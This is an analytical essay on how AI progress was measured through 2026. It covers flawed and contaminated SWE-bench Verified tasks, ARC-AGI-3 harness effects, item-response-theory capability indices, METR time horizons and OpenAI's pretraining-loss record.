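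SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 tasks from open-source Python projects. The model gets a description of a problem and the code from before the fix, and its solution must pass hidden tests taken from the project. In the six months before February 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI, which had created this version of the benchmark in 2024, then stopped reporting scores on it.

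*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a review of the 138 tasks that the company's model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). In 49 tasks, the hidden tests required a particular implementation. For example, the tests for a task from the code checker Pylint fail any solution without a function called get_annotation, a name that the description never mentions. In another 26, the tests checked for behaviour that the description didn't ask for. For example, a task from the mathematics library SymPy describes one bug, but its tests cover three.

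If the 82 faulty tasks were all unsolvable, the highest possible score would be 418 out of 500, or 83.6%. The best model was already within three points of that limit, so the slowdown is poor evidence that coding ability had stalled.

In practice, GPT-5.2 solved 31 of these tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, from the web framework Django, the hidden tests required a parameter that the description didn't specify, and the model recalled it from a later release. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to test three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, on what they could recall about every task in the benchmark. Each model could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem description for some tasks.

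Later scores fit this picture. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 87.6% in Amin's data, or 438 tasks, so at least 20 of its successes must be on tasks that the engineers found faulty. Some of those may be lucky guesses, but others are likely due to remembered details. The later part of the steep rise on SWE-bench Verified is suspect for the same reasons as the slowdown, which weakens Stanford HAI's use of that rise as a sign of continuing progress.

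OpenAI had an interest in the verdict, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 held the top score at the time. But it published examples that anyone can check, and Epoch AI also labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. OpenAI recommended replacing it with SWE-bench Pro, where the same questioning turned up fewer and milder leaks and no model could reproduce a complete fix word for word.

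### A new test that filled up in six months

Models can also saturate a benchmark soon after its release, but their early scores on ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, were low. The benchmark consists of small turn-based games without instructions, so players have to discover the rules and the goal by trial and error. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that humans could solve every game, while frontier models scored under 1%.

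| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best models at launch | under 1% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The July scores are from The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, and the September scores are from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the November results in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

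The two columns differ because of the harness, the software around a model that determines which tools it can use and what it remembers between requests (The Next Web, *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*). In July, the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every move. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a rerun that kept the reasoning and condensed older material to save space. In the rerun, Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first. The score rose from 7.8% to 38.3%, nearly fivefold, but OpenAI's title claims a tripling, so the two scores may not cover the same set of games.

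ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on a standard harness and an adapted one. In the standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The adapted harness uses OpenAI's features for preserving reasoning and condensing long conversations. Across different levels of reasoning effort, Astra scored from 17.5% to 62.7% on the standard harness and from 96.7% to 99.9% on the adapted one. The best adapted run cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the best standard run.

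These scores measure different things. The standard harness compares models under the same minimal conditions, while the adapted one comes closer to showing what a customer can get from the product. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, objects to harnesses built around the benchmark but accepts general settings that any customer can use, as long as testers report the settings and the cost.

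Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels, so brute-force trial and error doesn't explain the adapted result. ARC Prize had expected humans to remain more efficient than AI in this way. It still doesn't treat a full score as proof of human-level general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most real-world problems.

OpenAI announced in *GPT-6 Astra* that the model "saturates" ARC-AGI-3 and the hardest tier of FrontierMath, where it scored 98%. OpenAI uses "saturates" to mean that one model has nearly full marks. Akhtar and colleagues would also require several top models to have indistinguishable scores. A test on which one model scores 99.9% may still separate its rivals, but it leaves little room to measure further progress by the leader. Between September and November, OpenAI's best score rose by 0.1 points on the adapted setup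 and by 7.6 on the standard one.

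## Statistical scales that compare models across benchmarks

Benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*, and a saturated benchmark can't measure further progress. To compare models over longer periods, Epoch AI, Artificial Analysis and others use item response theory, a method school examiners use to compare pupils who sat different papers in different years. It estimates the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the tests together, from who scored what on which test. Scores on the resulting scales rise through 2025 and into 2026. Whether the rise has sped up or slowed down is much harder to settle, because the answer depends partly on how the scale is built.

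### From a score to an ability

The basic formula is the S-shaped curve from earlier, score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))), where C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the steepness of the curve. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a steepness of 0.15, a model with an ability of 140 scores 50%, and models at 150, 160 and 170 score 82%, 95% and 99%. The three 10-point increases in ability raise the score by 32, 13 and 4 percentage points.

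Item response theory runs this calculation backwards. A score of 50% means odds of 1 to 1 between right and wrong answers. The other three scores correspond to odds of about 4.5, 20 and 90 to 1, so every ten points of ability multiply the odds by 4.5. Taking logarithms turns equal multiplications into equal steps:

C = D + ln(p / (1 − p)) / α,

where p is the score as a fraction. Anyone who knew a benchmark's difficulty and steepness could convert a score on it into an ability. Nobody knows them in advance, so they have to come from the same table of scores as the abilities.

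### Linking one test to another

Suppose there is an old test and a new one, both with a steepness of 0.15, and only model B has taken both.

| Invented case | Old test | New test | Estimated ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | – | 130 |
| Model B | 95% | 18% | 150 |
| Model C | – | 50% | 160 |

If we set the old test's difficulty at 130, A's ability is 130 and B's is 150. B's score of 18% on the new test puts its ability ten points below that test's difficulty, so the new test's difficulty is 160. C scored 50% on the new test, so its ability is also 160. Models A and C took different tests and both scored 50%, but C's ability is 30 points higher. A leaderboard that showed only scores on the newest test would have risen from 50% to 95%, dropped to 18% and climbed back to 50%.

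One shared model is enough only when both steepness values are known, as they were here. Otherwise, B's 18% could come from a steep test slightly above its level or a shallow test far above it. A second shared model with a different ability distinguishes these cases, because a steeper test spreads the two scores further apart. More shared models average out the noise.

Ho and colleagues linked 38 benchmarks this way, using 1,324 scores from 179 models, which cover about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They left out any model with fewer than four scores. Their program starts with every ability and difficulty at 0 and every steepness at 1, then adjusts these values to minimize the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty on extreme values. The program doesn't use release dates or training compute, so it doesn't assume the upward trend they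 found over time.

Benchmark scores don't determine the scale's zero point or the size of its unit. Adding 10 to every ability and difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged, and so does doubling all of them while halving every steepness. Ho and colleagues fixed both by giving an older benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a steepness of 1. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which grew out of the same work, fixes them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

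The best models gained 0.55 units a year on the original scale, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 0.67. That is roughly 13 ECI points a year, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are 0.84 units apart on the original scale and 20 points apart on the ECI.

The single ability number predicts scores fairly well. On average, it accounts for 71% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% on those with more than 40. These figures are probably slightly too high because the fit used the same scores.

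### The ECI after its Bayesian revision

According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the current index keeps the same formula but fits it with a Bayesian method. As late as September 2026, Epoch AI estimated its margins of error by bootstrapping, which means refitting the scale to many random resamples of the data. The Bayesian method computes a range of plausible values for every ability, difficulty and steepness at once. Epoch AI reports a model's average ability as its ECI, with an interval that has a 90% probability of containing the true value if the assumptions hold. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 have no interval because they define the scale.

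It also gives each benchmark its own noise level. The noise is largest for scores near 50% and shrinks toward 0% and 100%, as sampling error does. Eligibility is stricter than in the original paper. A model needs four scores between 10% and 90%, whereas Ho and colleagues required only four scores, whatever their values.

Benchmarks differ widely in their fitted steepness, which strongly affects how soon they saturate. Epoch AI compares ARC-AGI and WeirdML, which have the same difficulty (145.4) but steepness values of 0.21 and 0.08. When a model's ECI rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI, but only from 39% to 59% on WeirdML. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 13 ECI points on ARC-AGI and about 35 on WeirdML, which at recent rates of progress is about one year and two and a half years, respectively.

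Since every estimate depends on every score, adding new models and tests can change existing estimates. In Epoch AI's data from the end of 2025, Gemini 3 Pro led GPT-5.2 by 154.0 to 152.0. By September 2026, GPT-5.2 was marginally ahead, 153.3 to 153.1, though neither model had changed. A gap of a point or two on the ECI is therefore weak evidence that one model is better than another.

Contamination and benchmark-specific training inflate ability estimates as well as raw scores. Some of the ECI's data comes from developers, who may publish only their best results. Epoch AI adds data from its own tests and independent leaderboards, which include unflattering scores too.

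### Saturated tests make weak links

*Epoch AI's Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index* calls the index "saturation-proof", which is true only while some of its benchmarks are still hard. The formula shows why. If a test has n questions, the sampling error in a model's estimated ability is about

1 / (α √(n p(1 − p))).

With 200 questions and a steepness of 0.15, the error is 0.9 points for a model that scores 50% and 4.7 points for one that scores 99%. The larger error equals about four months of progress at the ECI's recent pace. If a new model and its predecessor shared only tests this close to saturation, it would be hard to distinguish a stall from a normal release.

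Faulty answer keys make this worse. If errors cap every model's score at 90% on the invented benchmark above, the curve still runs to 100%, so every model that reaches the cap gets an estimated ability about 15 points above the benchmark's difficulty, however good it is. A scale built from many such benchmarks would flatten for the same reason raw scores do.

Very hard tests have the opposite problem. When Ho and colleagues fitted their scale, few models had done well on the newest benchmarks, so most scores lay on the flat bottom of the curve. They think this led them to overestimate how difficult those benchmarks are.

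### The Progress Index and a replay of old leaderboards

Artificial Analysis also used item response theory to build the Progress Index, its scale for comparing models over time, from its own evaluations. When a model is tested at several levels of reasoning effort, Artificial Analysis plots the highest-scoring level. The Progress Index has an advantage over the ECI in that one organisation ran all the tests, but its results also depend on which tests that organisation chose.

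The newsletter datamager used old Artificial Analysis leaderboards from the Internet Archive to link four eras of the Intelligence Index on one scale, with OpenAI's o1 fixed at 1,200. The top published score fell from 69 in August 2025 to 61 in the summer of 2026, but on the linked scale the top score rose from 1,571 (GPT-5) to 1,900 (GPT-5.6 Sol).

Old scores never change on datamager's scale. New tests are calibrated against models that already have a score, and those tests are then used to score new models. This keeps the history tidy, but any error in an early score remains and carries over into later ones. The ECI instead re-estimates everything. As a check, datamager re-measured some frozen models on a newer set of tests. Their scores stayed within 1%, whereas the published index moved by 30% on average. The code was not public, so this evidence is only suggestive, but it agrees with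 the direction of the linked series in the section on published scores.

### Tests for a change of pace

Epoch AI looked for a change in the ECI's growth among models released between December 2021 and December 2025. It kept only the 17 models that set a new high score when they were released. It then compared one straight line through those scores with two lines meeting at a break, trying 5,000 possible break dates.

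When Epoch AI fitted two lines to the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) over time, the best-fitting date for the change in slope was 8 April 2024. The top score rose by about 8 points a year before that date and about 15 points a year after it. Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so Epoch AI compared the fits on two standard criteria that penalise extra parameters. Two lines did better on both, by factors of 13.5 and 5.7. When Epoch AI resampled the data 2,000 times, two lines scored better than one in 90% of the samples on one criterion and about 80% on the other. The size of the speed-up is much less certain than its existence, with a 90% interval from 1.3 to 3.1 times.

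The 90% interval for the break ends in August 2024, a month before the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, came out. People usually credit the acceleration to these models, which write out long chains of working before they answer. The estimated break is probably too early because the two lines had to meet. If ability jumped in September, two connected lines would best approximate the jump by bending earlier.

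Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) removed that restriction. It fitted eight kinds of curve to each of four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizons (the length of task a model can finish), an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index made from WeirdML. It fitted each curve to the early data, used it to predict the following six months, and then moved the window forward by one model. This is a better test than closeness of fit, since a flexible curve can follow past data closely and still forecast badly.

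On the first three measures, the best predictions came from fitting two lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The reasoning line started higher and rose two to three times as fast. Several smoothly accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so the data can't distinguish a one-time increase in pace from continuous acceleration. The result also held when Epoch AI interpolated between releases to avoid mistaking more frequent releases for faster progress.

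WeirdML scores showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted them best. Epoch AI suggests that this is because WeirdML allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that developers haven't trained for. There was also only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models. The three measures that did accelerate consist largely of programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers, so developers can train models on many problems. The acceleration may not extend to work that is harder to check.

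The April study is a limited test for a plateau because Epoch AI constrained its smooth curves to grow at a constant or rising rate. Only the fits made of separate straight segments could have shown a slowdown. That was reasonable for a study of acceleration, but the results don't show that a plateau was seriously considered and ruled out.

### Where the ECI stood in 2026

Epoch AI updated the comparison with data from 1 September 2026. The best reasoning models had gained 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for the best earlier models.

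| Model | Released | ECI | 90% interval | New record? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | fixed | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.1 | 151.3–155.1 | Yes |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 153.0–157.2 | Yes |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 158.6 | 156.1–161.2 | Yes |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 | Yes |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 | Yes |
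| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 161.1 | 158.7–164.4 | No |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 161.6 | 158.9–164.7 | No |

The record rose at 14.8 points a year from o1-mini in September 2024 to GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025, and at practically the same rate, 15.0 points a year, from then to Fable 5 in June 2026. No model beat Fable 5 in the remaining twelve weeks of the data, so the rate since December drops to about 10 points a year if measured up to 1 September.

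The twelve weeks without a record in the summer look like an ordinary gap between releases. Fifteen weeks passed between o1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in the winter of 2024–25, in the middle of the fast period. Judging by the Intelligence Index, stronger models followed the summer gap in September and November.

The trend also gives a rough idea of what a plateau would look like on this scale and how soon it would show. Epoch AI's line predicts a record of about 168 for mid-November, with a 90% interval of about 164 to 174 for a new record-setting model. The lower end of this interval rose past Fable 5's score of 162.5 in mid-September. From then on, a new record only slightly above that score would have been surprising, so a near-complete stall starting in June would have become visible in about three months.

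A slowdown is harder to detect. If the record had grown from June at 7 points a year, half the usual pace, it would have stayed inside the interval until about January 2027. For roughly half a year, the ECI would have been consistent with both a slowdown and steady progress.

### Whether the units are equal

A claim about the pace of progress needs a scale with equal units, so that a ten-point gain means as much at 150 as at 110. Epoch AI says that, in theory, a ten-point jump should be equally "impressive" anywhere on the scale. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on measuring AI progress, argues that the data cannot support this.

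The essay first argues that the equal steps come from the S-shaped curve, which is an assumption. Other S-shaped curves can fit benchmark data just as well. In the invented benchmark at the start of this section, scores of 50%, 82%, 95% and 99% were ten points apart on the scale. Examiners sometimes use a different curve, based on the normal distribution, which has thinner tails. With that curve, the same four scores give steps in the ratio 100 : 84 : 68, so steady progress becomes a slowdown even though the models' answers have not changed.

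In practice the effect is smaller than this suggests. The two curves differ mainly in the tails, and a scale with overlapping tests can measure most models near the middle of at least one test's range. The essay describes the choice of curve as a fairly minor problem that would change the gaps between particular models but not the broad picture.

Its more serious argument is that the mix of benchmarks changed. Benchmark designers choose tasks that will separate the current models from one another. Around 2024 they produced a wave of new benchmarks, mostly in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which are on average about 1.5 times as steep as the older ones. Steeper benchmarks measure ability more precisely, so they have more influence on the estimates. "General ability" may therefore have shifted towards mathematics and coding just when developers released models that were especially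 good at both. The index would then speed up even if ability in other areas was growing at its old pace.

The same suspicion applies to time horizons. METR's task set combines short tasks with longer ones, and progress appears to speed up at about the point where models move from the short tasks to the longer ones. If *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* is right about this, the acceleration in the ECI and the acceleration in time horizons don't confirm each other, because both scales join different sets of tasks at the same point. The essay describes its evidence as far from conclusive.

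WeirdML shows no acceleration, which both explanations predict. The essay's explanation predicts this because WeirdML is a single benchmark and has no seam, and Epoch AI's does because developers hadn't trained for its conditions. Running many models from before and after 2024 on one fixed set of tasks, wide enough to challenge all of them and not mostly mathematics or code, would help to decide between the two explanations.

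The replayed leaderboards offer a direct comparison, since three OpenAI models have scores on both datamager's scale and the ECI.

| Step | datamager, points per year | ECI, points per year |
|---|---|---|
| o1 to GPT-5 (December 2024 – August 2025) | 581 | 11.5 |
| GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 Sol (August 2025 – July 2026) | 357 | 12.0 |

These rates follow from the published scores and release dates. On one scale progress slowed by almost 40%, and on the other it sped up very slightly. Some of the disagreement is noise, and the underlying tests differ. But both scales apply the same theory to the same three models, and someone who had seen only one scale could have confidently reached a different conclusion about whether progress slowed than someone who had seen only the other.

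On both scales, GPT-5 ranks above o1 and GPT-5.6 Sol ranks above GPT-5, and unequal units can't reverse that order. The scales are therefore good evidence that the best models have kept improving, but rather poor evidence on whether the pace has doubled or halved.

### One ability or several

Even the order of the models is meaningful only to the extent that a single ability explains their scores. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified than their overall ability predicted, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Gemini models tended to do better than predicted on GeoBench. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, a later Epoch AI analysis, also points to a second dimension in the scores. Epoch AI now publishes separate versions of the ECI for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. A model with a general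 ECI of 155 and a mathematics ECI of 160 would do as well in mathematics as a typical model with a general ECI of 160.

People fit the single scale even less well than models do. Most humans find the ARC-AGI puzzles easy but score near chance on GPQA's science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern, so no single ranking of the benchmarks by difficulty fits both. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, 2026) therefore estimates four abilities for every test-taker. Each benchmark weights the four differently, and strength in one can compensate for weakness in another. The lab named them fluid intelligence (abstract puzzles), scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities (long practical tasks), and "legacy QA" (older question-and-answer tests), based on the benchmarks that depend most on each.

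The four abilities predict held-out scores far better than a single one does. But the table of scores is only 6% full, with about six scores per test-taker, and from these data alone, repeated runs produced two different sets of four abilities. The lab had to assume that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything, and that each new release in a model family probably improves on the last. With both assumptions, all ten runs agreed on the four abilities, although four of the runs still placed the human groups and some older models differently.

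The lab reports no sign that the best models are slowing down on the three axes it forecasts. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the second assumption slightly raises the estimates for newer models, and raises them more when the gap between releases is longer. Enough benchmark scores can outweigh this effect, but recent models often have few. The ECI makes no such assumption about release dates. The fourth axis has no trend to examine, because nobody has run the older tests that define it on current frontier models.

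*Tracking AI Progress Across 18 Cognitive Dimensions* recommends the ADeLe framework, which instead rates the difficulty of questions on 18 separate scales. Unlike ECI scores, a model's ADeLe scores don't shift when another model is added, and each level corresponds to a description of what a model can do. The scales don't saturate, because their levels describe how hard a question is rather than how often models get it right, but measuring a model at the top of a scale still requires questions that hard.

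## Measures without a fixed top score

An ECI of 160 doesn't correspond to any particular piece of work. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses a more familiar unit, the time a skilled person would need for the same task. OpenAI has proposed a more abstract measure, how well a model predicts text that wasn't in its training data. Neither measure has a top score, but both can stop being informative, and neither covers work that nobody can grade automatically.

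### From human hours to a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, put together 170 tasks, mostly from software development, machine learning and cybersecurity. In one of the shortest, which takes a person three seconds, the model picks which of four file names is a shell script. In a nine-minute task, it finds and fixes a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. In an eight-hour task, it speeds up a tool for testing trading strategies by a factor of 30.

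Skilled people attempted most of the tasks against the clock, more than 800 times in all, for a total of 2,529 hours. The average time of the successful attempts became the task's length. Thirteen models then tried the tasks, and for each model the researchers fitted a logistic curve:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t))).

Here t is how long the task takes a human, h is the time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the model succeeds half the time. The ECI uses the same S-shaped curve, but METR bases a task's difficulty on human times instead of estimating it from the models' scores.

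Kwa and colleagues also calculated the length of task that models complete 80% of the time, which was roughly a fifth of the 50% horizon. On a curve with that slope, making a task five times as long divides the odds of success by four. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of around 50 minutes in March 2025, so it would complete about 80% of ten-minute tasks, half of 50-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. A model with a 50-minute horizon may therefore still fail at shorter tasks. These times are how long the tasks take humans, not how long the model works.

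### The 27-hour horizon

The original tasks soon became too short. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the set to 228 tasks in January and raised the number that take at least eight hours from 14 to 31. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported results on new, harder tasks. The best public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on the tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. The horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, whereas Kwa and colleagues had found that it doubled about every seven months in 2019–2025.

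A doubling time of 3.6 months gives about 3.3 doublings a year, or roughly tenfold growth. If that trend held, a 27-hour horizon would reach about 270 hours in a year, nearly seven weeks of full-time work. With a seven-month doubling time, it would reach about 89 hours.

Kwa and colleagues had extrapolated their trend to a horizon of one working month, 167 hours, between late 2028 and early 2031. Starting from 27 hours in November 2026, the horizon would reach 167 hours in the second half of 2027 at the faster rate and by the middle of 2028 at the slower one, so even a return to the old pace would beat the forecast. But the faster rate's doubling time of 3.6 months is an estimate from a fitted trend. Going from one hour to 27 in 20 months works out to one doubling every 4.2 months, and the tasks changed during that period.

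*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how much the trend depends on METR's choices by rerunning the analysis without treating the human times as exact. Those times are uncertain because some tasks had only a few human attempts, and METR used a rougher estimate where no human had succeeded. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation.

The horizons themselves are much less certain. Accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28–47%, because the times of people who succeed understate the difficulty of a task that many others fail. A systematic error as large as the differences between individual people could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would put a 27-hour horizon anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. Such an error wouldn't affect the trend, because multiplying every horizon by the same number leaves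 the doubling time unchanged. At the current rate, a factor of 2.3 equals only about four months of progress.

ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people. If it did, long tasks would look shorter than they are, and the true growth would be even faster.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted a more flexible curve to results from 26 models on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This may have exaggerated the best models' early growth, including some of the apparent acceleration around 2024. But they had passed this range by March 2025, so it can't explain the growth from one hour to 27 hours.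 Outside this range, Fithian found that difficulty rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time, as METR assumes.

### Whose 27 hours?

A task that takes a newcomer two hours may take someone who knows the project ten minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* recommends thinking of a two-hour task as one that takes a new hire or freelancer two hours. On tasks from METR's own code, Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. If the same ratio held for the new tasks, a maintainer would need between 1.5 and 5.5 hours to do what takes a contractor 27 hours.

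The horizon also depends on the type of work. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, but the absolute horizons differed, and it expects the horizons for all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared benchmark-based horizons with figures from OpenAI and Google on the AI work done inside the two companies. At 80% success, the horizons predicted from the models' ECI scores were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Naam mainly criticizes the extrapolations that other people make from METR's chart, and METR's own caveats would lead us to expect roughly this kind of large, constant gap. The finding that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations did is harder to dismiss, because a constant gap would leave the growth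 rates equal. Either the internal figures or the extrapolations must therefore leave something out.

### Running out of tasks

A time horizon has no maximum, but it is estimated from tasks of limited length. Suppose a set contains 30 tasks of 32 hours each and nothing longer. A model that completes 24 of them has an 80% success rate and, on the slope described above, a horizon of 160 hours. Completing three more raises the estimate to about 410 hours. Both estimates are far longer than any task in the set. If the model completes all 30, the data put no upper limit on its horizon.

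Longer tasks are the obvious remedy, but they are expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that two human attempts at each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take over 3,200 hours of specialist time and easily cost more than a million dollars. That is more human time than Kwa and colleagues used for their entire set. If horizons grow tenfold in a year, the equivalent set a year later would need 320-hour tasks and 32,000 hours of human work. Each attempt would take a person eight weeks, during which the horizon would grow by about 40%.

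Even with unlimited money, the human comparison gets less useful as models improve. Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually match or beat the skilled humans tested on METR's coding and optimisation tasks. In optimisation tasks, the model tries to get the best result it can, such as the fastest possible program. Once a model's result is better than any human's, METR has no human time to assign to it. METR could find more skilled people, but the length of a task would depend on how hard METR had searched for them.

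A flat line in future time horizons would need checking against the task set. It would be good evidence of a stall in this kind of work if the best models failed about half of the longest tasks year after year, but not if they completed nearly all of them, because the tasks would then be too easy to show further gains. The growth up to November 2026 is strong evidence that software ability hadn't stalled.

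### Predicting unseen text

Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. It produces a base model. Later stages include reinforcement learning, in which the model tries problems and training strengthens the behaviour that scores highly.

Pretraining loss measures the base model alone. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation: take a text the model hasn't trained on, look up the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, and average the negative logarithms:

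loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n.

If a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the negative natural logs of those probabilities are 0.11, 0.69 and 2.30, and the loss is their average, 1.03. A lower loss is better. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so the loss is also called log-perplexity.

Perfect prediction would give a loss of zero, but real text is never perfectly predictable. For example, a programmer could have chosen a different name for a variable. The loss on any text therefore has a floor above zero, and nobody knows exactly where it is. A loss curve has to flatten as it approaches this floor, much as scores do near 100%.

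In November, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pachocki argues that the many techniques in modern AI mostly harness intelligence that comes from learning to predict text, and wants developers to use loss as a shared measure for safety standards. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 had about 0.91, and a model with a loss of about 0.76 started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. These losses correspond to typical (geometric mean) probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the correct token.

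Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two connected lines to OpenAI's published losses, leaving out one internal model. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. Standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown, since each doubling of computing power should lower the loss by less than the one before. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70. Loss would fall from 0.76 to that range in about five or six months at the recent rate, or roughly three years at the old rate.

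### A plateau in loss without a plateau in ability

Raschka reads the record as confirmation that pretraining isn't plateauing. This is right for 2026, but OpenAI's earlier numbers look a lot like a plateau. Loss fell by 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, about as much as the first fitted line falls over its whole length. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. GPT-5.2 was far more capable, mostly because of the later stages of training and reasoning before answering, neither of which affects a base model's loss.

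In 2026 the mismatch reversed. Loss broke sharply from its trend, but neither the ECI nor METR's own capability index, the MCI, did. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) summarises an explanation METR suggested on 5 December, that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. Loss measures how well a model predicts one token at a time, whereas a reasoning model can write thousands before it answers. A model with a much better loss might benefit less from those extra tokens than earlier models did, which would leave its overall ability on trend. METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a note that had less review than its usual reports.

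gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a fairly mundane explanation for the break itself, arguing that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described the base model that arrived around March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research bearing fruit at once. On this account, the steep line is one company catching up, and it should flatten again when the backlog is used up. That seems at least as plausible as a lasting change of pace, given that the second line covers only nine months. Other companies' records would help decide between the two. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, has since published Anthropic's curve, which also falls over time.

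### What one company's code can show

OpenAI measured every model on the same held-out files from its own codebase. Because the files are private, they are unlikely to have leaked into training data, as public benchmarks do. Loss also reflects small improvements that a pass-or-fail test would miss. These properties make it a good measure for comparing successive OpenAI base models.

Even that comparison has weak points. OpenAI acknowledges that the amount of held-out text is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the curve's shape could be an artefact of measurement. Newer models may have trained on other OpenAI code that resembles the test files, which would lower their loss without making them better at anything else.

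Don't Worry About the Vase also raises the question of whether OpenAI corrected for the new tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) it introduced with GPT-4o. If a model's total loss over a text is 910 and the tokenizer splits that text into 1,000 tokens, the loss is 0.91 per token. If a new tokenizer splits the same text into 900 larger tokens, the loss per token rises to 1.01, even though the model predicts the text equally well. An uncorrected switch could hide progress after GPT-4 and make the break in 2026 look sharper than it was.

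For the same reason, losses for two companies' models aren't comparable unless both companies use the same text and correct for their tokenizers. A given change in loss also doesn't correspond to a fixed change in the work a model can do. Don't Worry About the Vase quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, as saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

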